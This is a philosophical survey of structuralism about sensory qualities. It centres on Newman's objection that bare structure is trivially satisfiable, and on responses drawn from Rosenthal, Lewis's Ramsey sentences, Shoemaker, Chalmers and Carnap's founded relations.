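# Natural similarity relations as a condition on attributing sensory qualities

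## Quality spaces and Newman's objection

A mental quality is a qualitative property of a sensory state, such as the red of a visual sensation, the pitch of a heard note, or the sourness of a taste. Mental qualities come in families whose members resemble one another to different degrees. Orange is more like red than it is like green, and purple lies between red and blue. A quality space is an ordering of mental qualities by how similar they are. Structuralism about qualities is the view that a mental quality is nothing more than its position in such a space. On this view, being the red of a visual sensation is just standing in the right relations of similarity to orange, purple, green and the other colors.

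The view faces an objection that goes back to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. One can define relations with any pattern on any collection that has enough members. If having the pattern of the colours were enough for having colour qualities, a handful of coins would have them, and we would say almost nothing about a person, an animal or a machine by attributing red to it. A common reply is that only natural relations, which mark real similarities or divisions in the world, count as the similarity that fixes qualities.

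Structuralism appeals to philosophers because mental qualities otherwise seem to resist description. Thomas Nagel argued in the 1970s that no objective account of conscious qualities is possible, and Ned Block has suggested that words can at best point to something the listener must experience for himself. But if each quality has a place among others, one can describe that place, for example by telling someone who has never seen orange that it lies between red and yellow. Mathematically, a quality space is a set of points with some relations or functions on them, such as an order or a metric (a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of points). Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, traces the use of such spaces in the study of consciousness to Austen Clark and David Rosenthal in the early 1990s, and lists dozens of later proposals from philosophy, psychology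 and neuroscience.

### Rosenthal's theory

Most builders of quality spaces ask people to judge how similar their experiences are. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, distrusts such judgments because nobody can independently check which quality a person has on a given occasion. He starts instead from the stimuli, which an experimenter controls. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person if the person can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Experimenters establish this statistically, by counting how often the person indicates a difference over many trials.

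The construction starts with a colour sample, which one varies in every physical respect until the variation becomes just noticeable. One then repeats the procedure from each new sample. The space has a boundary where further variation yields something the individual cannot perceive at all. The result is a map of the stimuli that this individual can discriminate. To get from stimuli to mental qualities, Rosenthal argues that two stimuli are discriminable only if they elicit different qualities, so a map of the discriminable stimuli is also a map of the qualities. Each quality is the property that enables the individual to tell one stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. How alike two qualities are depends on how many just noticeable differences separate the corresponding stimuli.

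The counting has known difficulties. Clark objected that the distances between just noticeably different stimuli are not constant, and Nelson Goodman showed that the relation need not be symmetrical, since one sample may be just noticeably different from another but not the other way round. Rosenthal treats the asymmetries as the ordinary irregularity of fine measurement. He replies to Clark that there is no better measure of similarity, and points out that few people could say whether red is more similar to turquoise than to forest green. His theory specifies a relation, which matters for what follows. Similarity derives from discrimination, which one can test, and is not just whatever relation produces the right map.

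This account does not require the qualities to be conscious. In forced-choice tests, people can discriminate stimuli that they deny seeing, and Rosenthal takes this as evidence that mental qualities also occur unconsciously. He explains consciousness separately. A state's position in the quality space determines which quality it has, while on his higher-order theory, the state is conscious when its owner is aware, through a further thought, of being in it. Rosenthal allows that one could combine his account of qualities with another explanation of consciousness.

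A theory of this form can be applied well beyond humans. Researchers can find an animal's just noticeable differences by training it to respond differently to different stimuli. Rosenthal counts this as an advantage over methods that rely on judgments of relative similarity, which he sees no hope of applying to creatures without language. He also proposes a test for the part of the theory that concerns consciousness. Pigeons and chimpanzees, like people, sometimes miss a change in a display. If other measures showed that the animal had still registered the change, the best explanation would be that it perceived the change unconsciously but not consciously. Rosenthal doesn't discuss machines, but the method doesn't depend on neurons or speech, and a device that responds differently to different inputs and keeps track of its own states looks like a candidate for both parts of the theory.

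### Newman's theorem

Newman's objection was originally to a theory of physics that Bertrand Russell proposed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell argued that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of their unperceived causes in the outside world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman began by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the relation of the other. Logicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Newman's example was a group of people, some of whom are acquainted. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although ink lines and acquaintance have nothing else in common.

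Suppose all we know about the world is that some relation gives it the structure W. Newman objected that this is hardly knowledge at all, because for any collection with the number of objects W requires, there is a relation that gives it that structure.

The proof is short. Let Q be a set of target qualities with a distance d between every two of them, and let S be any set of states with as many members as Q. Because the numbers match, there is a one-to-one map f that takes each state in S to a quality in Q and leaves no quality out. Now define a distance on the states by

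d'(x, y) = d(f(x), f(y)).

In words, the distance between two states is the distance between the qualities that f assigns to them. This d' is a metric. It is never negative and is the same in both directions, because d is. It is zero only when x and y are the same state, because f never assigns the same quality to two states. Going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly, because the same holds of f(x), f(y) and f(z) in Q. By the definition of d', f preserves every distance, so S with d' has exactly the structure of Q with d.

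The same construction works for relations of any kind. We define the new relation to hold among states exactly when the old one holds among the qualities that f assigns to them. The collection can also have more members than the target structure needs. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out a version for this case, in which part of the collection carries the structure and the rest is unused. The proof doesn't depend on what the states are, so they could be brain states, days of the week or grains of sand.

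### Four coins and four hues

To illustrate the theorem, suppose four hues form a ring in the order red, yellow, green, blue, with blue next to red. Neighbours are at distance 1, and opposites (red and green, yellow and blue) are at distance 2. The states are four coins in a pocket: a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter.

A one-to-one map from the coins to the hues labels each coin with a different hue, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such maps. One of them labels the penny red, the nickel yellow, the dime green and the quarter blue. By the definition of d', the penny is then at distance 1 from the nickel, because red is at distance 1 from yellow, and at distance 2 from the dime, because red is at distance 2 from green. The distances between the other pairs of coins also match those between their hues, so the coins form a ring that matches the ring of hues.

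The 24 labellings yield only three distinct rings. If we shift every label one place round, all the distances stay the same. The ring of hues has eight such automorphisms, or isomorphisms from a structure to itself: four rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and four reflections. The labellings therefore fall into groups of eight that each give the same ring, and 24 divided by 8 is three. We can also check this directly, since the coin opposite the penny determines the whole ring and three coins could lie there.

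| Ring | Neighbours (distance 1) | Opposites (distance 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | penny–nickel, nickel–dime, dime–quarter, quarter–penny | penny–dime, nickel–quarter |
| B | penny–nickel, nickel–quarter, quarter–dime, dime–penny | penny–quarter, nickel–dime |
| C | penny–dime, dime–nickel, nickel–quarter, quarter–penny | penny–nickel, dime–quarter |

All three rings exist on the same coins at the same time. Each is a relation in extension, that is, a relation considered only as a set of ordered tuples, regardless of what the tuples have in common. Such a set exists as soon as its members do. Yet the rings conflict as accounts of similarity, since the penny and the dime are as different as red and green in ring A but are neighbours in B and C. If instantiating the ring were enough for having the hues, the coins would have them three times over, and the question of how similar the penny is to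 the dime would have no answer. Even within ring A, it remains open which coin is red, because each coin is red in two of the ring's eight labellings.

Newman's objection also applies to asymmetric quality spaces, and real ones may well be asymmetric. Rosenthal argues that if a space had an axis of symmetry, the qualities on one side would be identical with their mirror images on the other. By that reasoning, a perfectly regular ring of four hues would collapse into a single quality. Suppose instead that four qualities have six different pairwise distances. The only automorphism then leaves every quality in place, so any one copy of the structure settles which coin is which quality. But the number of copies rises from 3 to 24. In general, a target with n members and k automorphisms has n!/k copies on any n states, so ten qualities without any symmetry have 3,628,800.

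### The structure of experience

Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, carries the theorem over to claims of the form "the structure of conscious experience is E", where E consists of a domain C and a relation R. He finds that researchers who spell out what they mean by such a claim ask for two things:

- (C1) the elements of C are phenomenal properties of conscious experiences, that is, properties of what it is like to have them;
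- (C2) the relation R, as E specifies it, exists.

For a metric space of colours, (C1) means that the points are colour qualities and the numbers are experienced degrees of similarity. (C2) means that for any two colours there is a degree of similarity of the size that the metric assigns. Kleiner reads (C2) as requiring only that certain triples exist, each made up of two colours and a number. Given (C1) and enough elements, the theorem guarantees that these triples exist. He concludes that a claim based on these two conditions has no structural content beyond the number of phenomenal properties, and he proposes strengthening (C2) to fix this.

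Someone with an independent account of what makes a state a colour quality can say that (C1) rules out the coins because coins are not phenomenal properties. A structuralist has no such account, because structuralism uses position in the space to explain what makes a state a colour quality. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts don't provide one either, since they determine whether a state is conscious, not which quality it has. The views at issue here must therefore rely entirely on the relation to rule out the coins. Kleiner likewise concludes that if claims about structure are empty, so are two research programmes, one holding that structure is all we can know of experience and the other that structure is all there is to it.

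Human beings can avoid Newman's objection without a theory, by pointing. Someone can hold up two samples and say "alike in the way these are", and a listener who shares his language and his kind of vision will usually understand which similarity he means. Following Wittgenstein, Kleiner notes that pointing explains a word only to someone who already grasps the word's role in the language. Many animals have no suitable language, and he holds that language models do not use language as we do. For such systems we can only specify the structure abstractly, and the theorem applies fully.

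Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. Its algorithm takes a description of any physical system in a given state and returns an elaborate structure, which is meant to be the character of the system's experience. The theory does not include a translation of this structure into colours, sounds or pains. If the claim is only that the system's experience has this structure under some relation or other, it is true of any experience with enough phenomenal properties. Kleiner names Rosenthal's theory as another that addresses the structure of experience, and he expects more to follow as theories of consciousness are extended beyond the difference between conscious and unconscious.

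His point about language is a little too strong. He asserts rather than argues that language models use words differently from us, and shared language is not the only way to pick out a relation. An experimenter who trains a pigeon to peck at one colour and not at another has identified a relation among stimuli without sharing a language with the pigeon. Newman allowed that claims about structure are important when they concern the structure that "a given, definite, relation" sets up. Discrimination is such a relation, so Rosenthal's theory is less vulnerable to Newman's objection than its place on Kleiner's list suggests, at least where it is clear what counts as discriminating. This is fairly clear for a pigeon, but for a machine somebody must first decide which of the many differences among its responses and internal states are cases of telling two stimuli apart.

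### Which relations count?

How much damage the theorem does depends on how the structural claim is read. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, we replace all of a theory's non-logical terms with variables and assert only that something satisfies the result (an extreme case of a Ramsey sentence). We then know only something about how many things there are, and Newman is right. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism. Lutz argues that this knowledge is far from trivial, because we know the structure of the relations between the objects, though not which objects they are.

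Some relation arranges the four coins in a ring, but this is true of any four objects. The claim that similarity in weight arranges them in a ring is informative because it specifies the relation in advance and so can be false. In this case it is false, since weights lie along a line.

Votsis defends Russell's structuralism on related grounds, although Russell himself had admitted in a letter to Newman that he was wrong to say that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Votsis agrees that merely claiming that some relation has a given structure is uninformative, but he denies that structural realists stop there, since they find their structures by investigating relations among things they observe. He remarks that arithmetic alone gives the sum of 133 and 123, but a person who counts two heaps of those sizes still learns something about the heaps. The comparison is fair when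 there is an observed relation. In the case of the coins, nobody has observed anything, and the same is true of the states of an unfamiliar system until someone proposes a relation to measure.

Researchers can usually measure more than one relation among stimuli. W. V. Quine once suggested that a stimulus is more similar to a second than to a third if a response conditioned to the first carries over to the second but not to the third. Rosenthal rejects this, partly because the results would almost certainly differ with the type of response conditioned. His objection is good, but it also shows that several definite relations can hold among the same stimuli and order them differently. A structuralist needs a reason to say that one of these relations is the similarity that makes red what it is.

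Newman expected his opponents to distinguish between relations, perhaps by excluding "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between, like the bare lists of pairs in the table above. He thought this too easy to get round. If we number the coins from 1 to 4 round any of the three rings, the relation "bears a number that differs by 1 or by 3" is no longer a bare list, although it is plainly of no interest. The defence would then need to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman could find no criterion of importance for relations when we know only where they hold, so his opponents would have to count importance among the basic, unanalysable features of the world. He called this absurd, though later defenders of natural relations have accepted something very similar.

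He also said that a successful restriction must apply to relations among things that nobody perceives, and that logic alone must not guarantee that some favoured relation generates whatever structure we specify. Both demands carry over to sensory states. A restriction on similarity must distinguish among relations between states that we cannot point to, and under it most collections of states, including four coins in a pocket, must lack the structure of the colours. A structuralist then has to say which relations meet that standard, and to give a reason for counting them other than our wish to exclude the coins.

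## Defining sensory qualities by Ramsey sentences

A structuralist who defines red by its place among the other qualities cannot use "red" or the words for its neighbours in the definition, because he means to explain all of them together. David Lewis found a general way to write such definitions. He applied it to the new terms of scientific theories in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and to the names of mental states in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

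In Lewis's example, a detective tells the company in a country house how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. The listeners have never heard these names, but they can gather their meaning from the story, since X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. Lewis proposes to treat words for mental states the same way, with our common knowledge about the mind in place of the detective's story.

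### A theory of four cards

Suppose we show someone a red, a yellow, a green and a blue card. Let R, Y, G and B be the qualities of the visual states that she has when she looks at them, and let N be close similarity between qualities. A small theory about her has three clauses:

1. In good light, the red card causes a visual state with quality R, the yellow card one with Y, the green card one with G and the blue card one with B. No card causes a state with more than one of these qualities.
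2. R, Y, G and B are four different qualities. N holds in both directions between R and Y, Y and G, G and B, and B and R. It does not hold between R and G or between Y and B.
3. We show her one card as a sample and ask which of two others is more like it. If N holds between the sample's quality and the quality of only one of the two, she points to that one.

When the red card is the sample, the theory predicts that she will choose yellow over green and blue over green. It doesn't predict whether she will choose yellow or blue, because both are close to red. Each of the four cards yields two such predictions, so there are eight in all.

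Lewis divides the vocabulary of a theory into T-terms, which the theory introduces, and O-terms, which we understood before. The O does not stand for "observational". Any old term will do, including "cause" and "it is a law that", and we can understand a term without knowing how to analyse it. For now, only R, Y, G and B are T-terms, and N is an old term. We join the three clauses into one long sentence, the postulate, which we can write as

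T[R, Y, G, B].

Next we replace the T-terms with variables, which gives T[x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄]. Any four qualities that make this formula true, taken in order, are a realisation of the theory. If we then assert that there is at least one realisation, we have the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after F. P. Ramsey:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ ∃x₄ T[x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄].

The Ramsey sentence and the postulate imply exactly the same sentences free of T-terms, so we keep all eight predictions.

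Lewis argues that someone who introduces names in this way also implies that the theory has only one realisation. If two different trios fitted the detective's story, "X" would have nothing suitable to name. He therefore strengthens the Ramsey sentence to assert that exactly one quadruple realises the theory, and reads off the definition:

the red quality = the x₁ such that, for some x₂, x₃ and x₄, the quadruple (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and no other realises T.

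The right-hand side contains no word for a colour quality. The word "red" occurs in clause 1, but there it describes the surface of a card. Lewis suggests roughly defining a sensation of red as the state apt to be brought about by something red before one's open eyes in good light.

If nothing realises the theory, "the red quality" names nothing, like "the moon of Venus". If several quadruples realise it, the phrase also names nothing, like "the moon of Mars", because Mars has two moons. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed a weaker rule, on which the terms of a realised theory name the members of some realisation. Lewis objects that this makes the choice arbitrary when there are several realisations. He does allow the terms to name whatever comes nearest to realising the theory, if it comes near enough, so a person who gets one of the eight matches wrong may still have the red quality.

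Lewis wanted to show how we could learn from physiology what mental states are. If neuroscientists found that four patterns of activity in the visual cortex, and no others, realise the theory of the cards, it would follow logically that the red quality is the first of these patterns. They would not need to add this identity as a further hypothesis.

### Which terms keep their meaning

So far, N has kept its ordinary meaning, so the Ramsey sentence is true only if four qualities of the woman's visual states stand in this pattern of similarity. It would be false of someone who had memorised the eight right answers, and so pointed to the right cards, but whose experiences did not resemble each other in the required way. Newman's objection doesn't apply, because the sentence requires more than that some relation has the structure of a ring.

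This version depends on our understanding what similarity is when it holds between another person's inner states. Lewis discusses a parallel case in his reply to John Winnie, who had proved that scientific theories always have more than one realisation. Winnie's proof allowed old predicates such as "is bigger than" to change their application among unobservable things. Lewis replied that science is full of predicates that apply to both observable and unobservable things, and that we have no reason to deny them a fixed interpretation. This is convincing for "bigger", which means the same for molecules as for bricks, but less so for "similar in colour". Two cards are similar in colour because of how their surfaces look or reflect light, and experiences have no coloured surfaces. We need some account of what makes experiences similar, and a structuralist can't answer by saying that they have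 similar qualities.

At the other extreme, we could replace every non-logical term, including "card", "causes" and "points to". Eight coins would then satisfy the theory, four in place of the cards and four in place of the qualities, so only a claim about how many things there are would remain. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), gives a similar example from physics and calls the result "physics without physics". The claim that instants of time, ordered by "before", have the structure of the real numbers becomes the claim that some things, under some relation, have that structure.

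Philosophers of science who limit our knowledge to structure do not usually go that far. As Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain, they accept everything a theory implies about what we can observe and restrict themselves to structure only for the rest. For the cards, this means that words for stimuli and behaviour keep their meaning while N, like the four qualities, gives way to a variable:

∃X ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ ∃x₄ T[X, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄].

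Ketland proved a general theorem about sentences of this kind. He divides a theory's domain into observable and unobservable things, and replaces every predicate that applies to unobservable things, including mixed predicates, which relate them to observable ones. The variables range over all relations in extension. The Ramsey sentence is then true exactly when the theory has a model whose observable part matches the actual one and whose unobservable part has the right number of members. (A model is a collection of objects, with relations on them, of which the theory is true.)

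This argument extends Newman's. If the theory's Ramsey sentence is true, the actual objects and the relations that make it true form a model with the right observable part and the right number of unobservable members. Conversely, if the theory has such a model, Newman's construction carries its relations over to the actual objects, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

In the case of the cards, "causes" is a mixed predicate, since it connects a card with a visual state. If we replace it with a variable too, the Ramsey sentence is true as long as the eight predictions are correct and there are at least four unobservable things, such as four water molecules in the woman's left shoe. We pair each card with a molecule, assign the set of these pairs to the variable that replaced "causes", and list the pairs of molecules that make a ring. The first two clauses are then true by construction, and the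 third is true because she points as predicted.

The predictions are not trivial. If the red and green cards look alike to a person, she will match red with green rather than with yellow, and no choice of molecules will make the theory true. But we can no longer learn anything from the Ramsey sentence about her experience except how it affects her pointing.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman made a slightly stronger claim in 1985, that a Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true and there are enough things. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013) cites a counterexample by Ketland in which all the observable consequences are true but the Ramsey sentence is false. This correction doesn't affect the case of the cards, because when there are only finitely many observable things and predicates,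 a single sentence can describe them completely. If a theory had no model with the right observable part, it would imply that this sentence is false, and so would have a false observable consequence.

Lewis would not replace "causes", which for him is an old term with a fixed meaning. This rules out the molecules, because the red card doesn't cause any of them to be in her visual system. The realisers must now be qualities of states that the cards produce. But the relation among those states is still unconstrained. Whatever the four states are like, we can list the pairs that make the ring. Clause 3 still holds, because it requires only that she points to certain cards when certain pairs are on the list.

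To constrain the relation, we have to give the relation itself a causal role, for instance by adding that she points to the yellow card because its quality is similar to that of the red one. The theory then contains more than structure. *Some Model-Theoretic Remarks on the Ramsey Sentence*, a reply to Ketland, reaches a similar conclusion about physics. It argues that, with some adjustments, the Ramsey sentence can express a position between realism and the view that theories are only instruments of prediction, but that "structuralism" is a poor name for this position.

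### Similarity as a cause of belief

In *Phenomenal Similarity*, written in 1974, Shoemaker proposed a causal role of this kind for similarity. He started from Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Two things can both be grue although one is green and the other blue, so sharing a predicate does not make things alike. Likewise, for any way of sorting experiences into kinds, however contrived, we can define a relation that holds between two experiences to the extent that they share those kinds. Shoemaker asks what makes one of these relations genuine similarity.

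One answer is that each of us knows the relation from his own case and cannot define it. Shoemaker argues that this is incoherent unless similarity is connected with laws. Suppose a man names a feature of his present experience "P". To apply the name correctly tomorrow, he must rely on memory or induction, and both depend on lawlike connections between the feature and other events, including his later judgments. He can therefore name only projectible features, meaning that what holds of them in observed cases gives us reason to expect the same in new ones.

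His positive proposal is, roughly, that two experiences are similar if they stand in a relation that tends to make a person aware of a similarity between the objects he perceives. The tendency applies when he is conscious of both experiences together, or correctly remembers one while having the other. Under the same conditions, different experiences tend to make him believe that the objects differ. The objects only have to seem similar. In Lewis's format, N becomes the relation X such that, as a matter of law, pairs of experiences that stand in X tend to produce belief in a likeness and other pairs tend to produce belief in a difference. A full quality space would need degrees of both likeness and difference.

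Similarity between experiences can have a causal role even if no particular quality has one. Shoemaker imagines a man who keeps his paper clips in a blue box and his stamps in a yellow one. One day blue things begin to look to him as yellow things used to, and yellow things as blue things used to. When he wants a stamp for an envelope, he reaches for the blue box because it looks the way the yellow one did, and this is evidence that his spectrum has inverted. Once he adjusts, his experiences of blue things have the same causes and effects as before the inversion, although they are unlike his earlier experiences of blue things. Being caused by blue things and leading to the word "blue" therefore does not determine which quality an experience has. But the man's mistake with the boxes shows that similarity between his present and past experiences has effects of its own.

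In a stranger example, certain features of a person's colour experiences, which Shoemaker calls A-features, change into their inverses every minute, and her memory compensates so well that she never notices. He then defines B-features, which stay the same exactly when the A-features invert on schedule. This definition makes the B-features look as contrived as "grue", but he argues that they determine how things look to her, because sameness in B-features explains how she recognises things by their colour and tells them apart. On his account, whether we can dismiss a relation between experiences depends on what it explains, not just on whether its definition is awkward in some chosen vocabulary.

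Of the trivial realisations, the proposal excludes the coins and the molecules, because they produce no beliefs about likeness. It also excludes many arbitrary relations among genuine experiences, but only if "as a matter of law" keeps its meaning. Suppose a relation agrees with similarity on every pair of experiences a person ever has together, but disagrees on pairs she could have had and never does. If the definition only summarised what actually happens, this relation would satisfy it as well as similarity does. The relation fails once the definition also covers the pairs she could have had. The defence therefore depends on leaving causation and law in the definition as terms we already understand. Shoemaker accepts this, since he thinks similarity and lawlikeness belong together.

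Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi have defended structuralism about physics in a similar way, by adding operators such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, raises two difficulties. Scientists have often given up claims about what is physically necessary, so these claims are no safer than the ones that structuralists hoped to avoid. And to know which operator to use where, we seem to need the interpretation of the theory that we have given up. The first difficulty concerns people who retreat to structure to protect their claims from changes of theory, so someone who only wants to define red can ignore it. The second is more relevant, because it is fair to ask how we know that similarity causes belief in likeness before we know which relation similarity is. Lewis can reply that the causal claim is one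 of the platitudes that give "similar" its meaning, so we can know it first and look for the relation afterwards, as the detective's listeners know what X did before they know who X is.

Gareth Evans raised a different objection in discussion with Shoemaker. Everybody knows that any two objects are alike in some respect, so the belief in the definition must be that they are alike in a perceptible respect. But a perceptible property seems to be one that tends to produce similar experiences, which would make the definition circular. Shoemaker doubted that the circularity was unavoidable and thought it might be harmless anyway. Lewis's method supports him here because it defines all the new terms at once, so we can replace "similar", "perceptible" and "believes" together even if they depend on one another. But the more of these terms we replace, the more we must rely on the remaining ones, such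 as "causes", "card" and "points to", to exclude unwanted realisations.

### Chalmers's coordinates

A structuralist can also describe experience by coordinates instead of by a single similarity relation. David Chalmers recommends this to structuralists, though he rejects their view. *Phenomenal Structuralism* (Chalmers 2012) discusses Goodman's worry that a single similarity relation is not enough to recover the character of experience. If we know only that a person has two experiences that differ in every respect, we know very little about either.

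For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that experience consists only of colours spread over a flat visual field. Let A be the set of numbers from −1 to 1. Two numbers from A specify a place in the field by its horizontal and vertical position. Three specify a colour by its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. A total visual state is a function from A² to A³, which assigns a colour to every place. If bright red is (1, 0, 1), the state of someone who sees nothing but bright red is the function whose value is (1, 0, 1) everywhere.

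How much we learn from the function depends on what we add about the five dimensions. On the strong reading, we specify them as phenomenal redness, phenomenal blueness, brightness, left–right and up–down. Chalmers finds it plausible that this captures the full character of the state, but he doubts that it is a structural description, because only someone who already has the concept of phenomenal redness can understand it. He tests this with Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. We could tell her any mathematical facts about the experience of seeing a rose, and she still would not know what the experience is like.

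On the weak reading, we specify only that the dimensions are phenomenal, that is, dimensions of conscious experience. The function might then describe sounds, instead of colours, spread over a two-dimensional field. Chalmers notes that some structuralists will deny that this is possible, because they think sights and sounds ultimately differ in structure. He also notes that Newman's problem returns if any function from states to A counts as a phenomenal dimension, because we could then give the states whatever coordinates we liked. He suggests that, to prevent this, the dimensions may have to correspond to natural or fundamental aspects of experience.

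The intermediate reading specifies that three of the dimensions are dimensions of colour and two are dimensions of space, without saying which is which. This excludes sounds, but "colour" and "space" in this sense are not structural notions either, and the colours themselves remain undetermined. For example, (1, 0, 1) is a pure red if the coordinates are redness, blueness and brightness, in that order, but a pure blue if the first two are swapped.

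Chalmers thinks the most consistent course for a structuralist is to adopt the weak reading and deny that it leaves anything out. He believes Carnap would have dismissed talk of inverted spectra as meaningless. When comparing two people, a structuralist can say that if your red and my red have the same place in the same structure, there is no further question whether they are alike. But a structuralist can't say this about red and blue in one person, who can see both at once and tell them apart. A description that fits both colors equally well leaves out a difference that everyone accepts.

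### Qualities with the same role

The failure in Chalmers's example comes from a symmetry among the hues, not from the number of relations on a set of states. If we leave out brightness, his four pure hues are red at (1, 0), blue at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and yellow at (0, −1). They form a square whose sides join the same neighbours as the ring of the four cards. Exchanging the two coordinates reflects the square, swapping red with blue and green with yellow. This reflection is one of the ring's eight automorphisms.

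Suppose we define the four qualities by clause 2 alone, and N keeps its meaning. The quadruple (R, Y, G, B) realises the clause, but so does (G, Y, R, B), which swaps red and green. Green is close to yellow, yellow to red, red to blue and blue to green, while green is not close to red, nor yellow to blue. In general, an automorphism of the ring preserves N, and therefore the truth of everything we can express with N and logic. Applying an automorphism to one realisation therefore gives a realisation, and the clause has eight in all. As a result, "the red quality" names nothing under Lewis's rule, while under Carnap's it names some member of the ring, which could be any of the four.

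A structuralist could give up the definition and keep only the Ramsey sentence. He would then say that a creature has four qualities arranged in a ring by similarity, without saying that any of them is red. This is still informative, because N has its meaning and the claim could be false. But it doesn't tell us whether the creature has sensations of red.

Clause 1 requires the red quality to be the one that the red card causes, so only one quadruple realises the theory. But the cause alone then determines which quality is red. Suppose two people's spectra have been inverted relative to each other since birth, so that each has the quality for red cards that the other has for green. If we apply the definition to each person separately, both have the red quality when they look at the red card, however different their experiences are. Shoemaker found a similar result paradoxical when other philosophers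 accepted it for pain. A structuralist may reply that the two people's experiences don't really differ, but he would then be relying on the cards, rather than on red's position among the other qualities, to single out red.

The alternative is to add asymmetries to the structure. Suppose yellow is lighter than the other three, which are equally light, and "lighter" keeps its meaning. An automorphism must now leave yellow in place, and therefore also blue, its opposite. This reduces the eight automorphisms to two, the one that moves nothing and the one that exchanges red and green. If we then make red darker than green, only the first remains, and each quality has a role of its own. These additions also limit undetected spectrum inversion. Someone whose yellow and blue had changed places would judge the blue card to be the lightest. With only the first addition, an exchange of red and green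 would still go unnoticed.

Privileging one relation does not remove the need for these additions. A good reason to count only one of the coins' three rings as similarity would rule out the other two, but all eight labellings of that ring would remain. However natural N is, red and green are still interchangeable in the ring.

Asymmetry is not enough by itself either, since Newman's objection also applies to irregular patterns once variables replace both "close" and "lighter". To single out red by its position, a structuralist needs relations with fixed meanings, and the pattern of qualities under those relations must have no automorphism except the one that maps every quality to itself.

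## Restricting the definition to natural relations

The number of properties two things share can't define how similar they are if every set of things counts as a property. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, pointed out in the 1960s that any two things then have exactly as many properties in common as any other two.

From n things we can form 2ⁿ sets, because each thing is either in a set or out of it. Any two of the things are together in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets, because the sets that contain both can differ only in which of the other n − 2 things they contain. For example, we can form 16 sets from a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter. Four of them contain both the penny and the nickel: the set of just those two, the two with the dime, the two with the quarter, and all four coins. Every other pair of coins is also together in four sets, and for each pair there are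 four sets that contain neither coin.

The pairs differ only if we ignore some sets or give them less weight. If we count just the copper-coloured coins and the silver-coloured coins, the nickel and the dime share a property, while the penny shares none with either. But then our choice of sets determines which things are similar. Nelson Goodman and Lewis both made this point but drew opposite conclusions. Goodman thought the weights come from our habits and interests and change with them. Lewis came to think that some properties are privileged regardless of our interests.

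Goodman can agree that orange is more like red than like green, as long as he may add that this is so by the standards we happen to use. He need not claim that nothing is ever more similar to one thing than to another. Dorr and Hawthorne complain in *Naturalness* that enthusiasts for natural properties often attribute such wild claims to their opponents.

A structuralist about qualities faces a further difficulty, because the obvious properties to count when comparing two sensations, such as being reddish or bright, are the qualities he wants to explain. He can instead count other properties, such as physical properties of the sensory states, or he can treat a similarity relation as privileged in its own right and derive the qualities from it, as Carnap did.

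### Carnap's founded relations

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau*, Carnap tried to define all the concepts of science from a single relation. His basic elements are a person's whole momentary experiences, and the relation holds between two of them when the person recollects one as similar to the other. Carnap treated these experiences as having no parts, so he could not say that a shade of blue is an ingredient of some of them and had to construct the shade from the relation.

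MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, describes how Carnap first collects experiences into similarity circles and then narrows these circles down to quality classes. All the members of a circle are similar to one another, and no experience outside it is similar to every member. The quality class for a shade of blue is meant to contain only the experiences in which we would ordinarily say that shade occurs.

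Carnap did not want to leave even this one relation unexplained. He held that the contents of two people's experience are incomparable, and that science can be objective only because the structure of experience is the same for everyone. His illustration was a railway map. We can describe the stations one by one, or say which stations lie on the same line, or give only the pattern of the network without saying what the dots and lines stand for. He wanted science to use only descriptions of the last kind. Near the end of the book, in sections 153 to 155, he therefore replaced the name of his relation with a variable. Chalmers, in *Carnap's Second Aufbau and David Lewis's Aufbau*, illustrates the result with a world of three experiences:

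∃r ∃x ∃y ∃z (r(x, y) & r(y, z) & ¬r(x, z)).

Carnap saw at once that this definition was too easy to satisfy, in the same year that Newman published his objection to Russell. For Carnap a relation was just a list of pairs, so rearranging the experiences gives new lists with the same pattern. Suppose the person recollects the first experience as similar to the second, and the second as similar to the third. Swapping the second and third gives a list that links the first to the third and the third to the second. Three experiences have six orders, so six lists have this pattern, and only one of them is recollection of similarity.

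His remedy was to require that the relation be founded. The pairs in a founded relation "have something in common that can be experienced", whereas the pairs in an arbitrary list need have nothing in common. If N stands for "is founded", the sentence becomes

∃r (N(r) & ∃x ∃y ∃z (r(x, y) & r(y, z) & ¬r(x, z))).

Carnap could now describe his basic relation without naming it, as the founded relation from which one can construct the rest of science in a certain way. He saw no way to define foundedness, so he took it as basic. He also told readers they could skip these three sections, and Chalmers suspects they embarrassed him.

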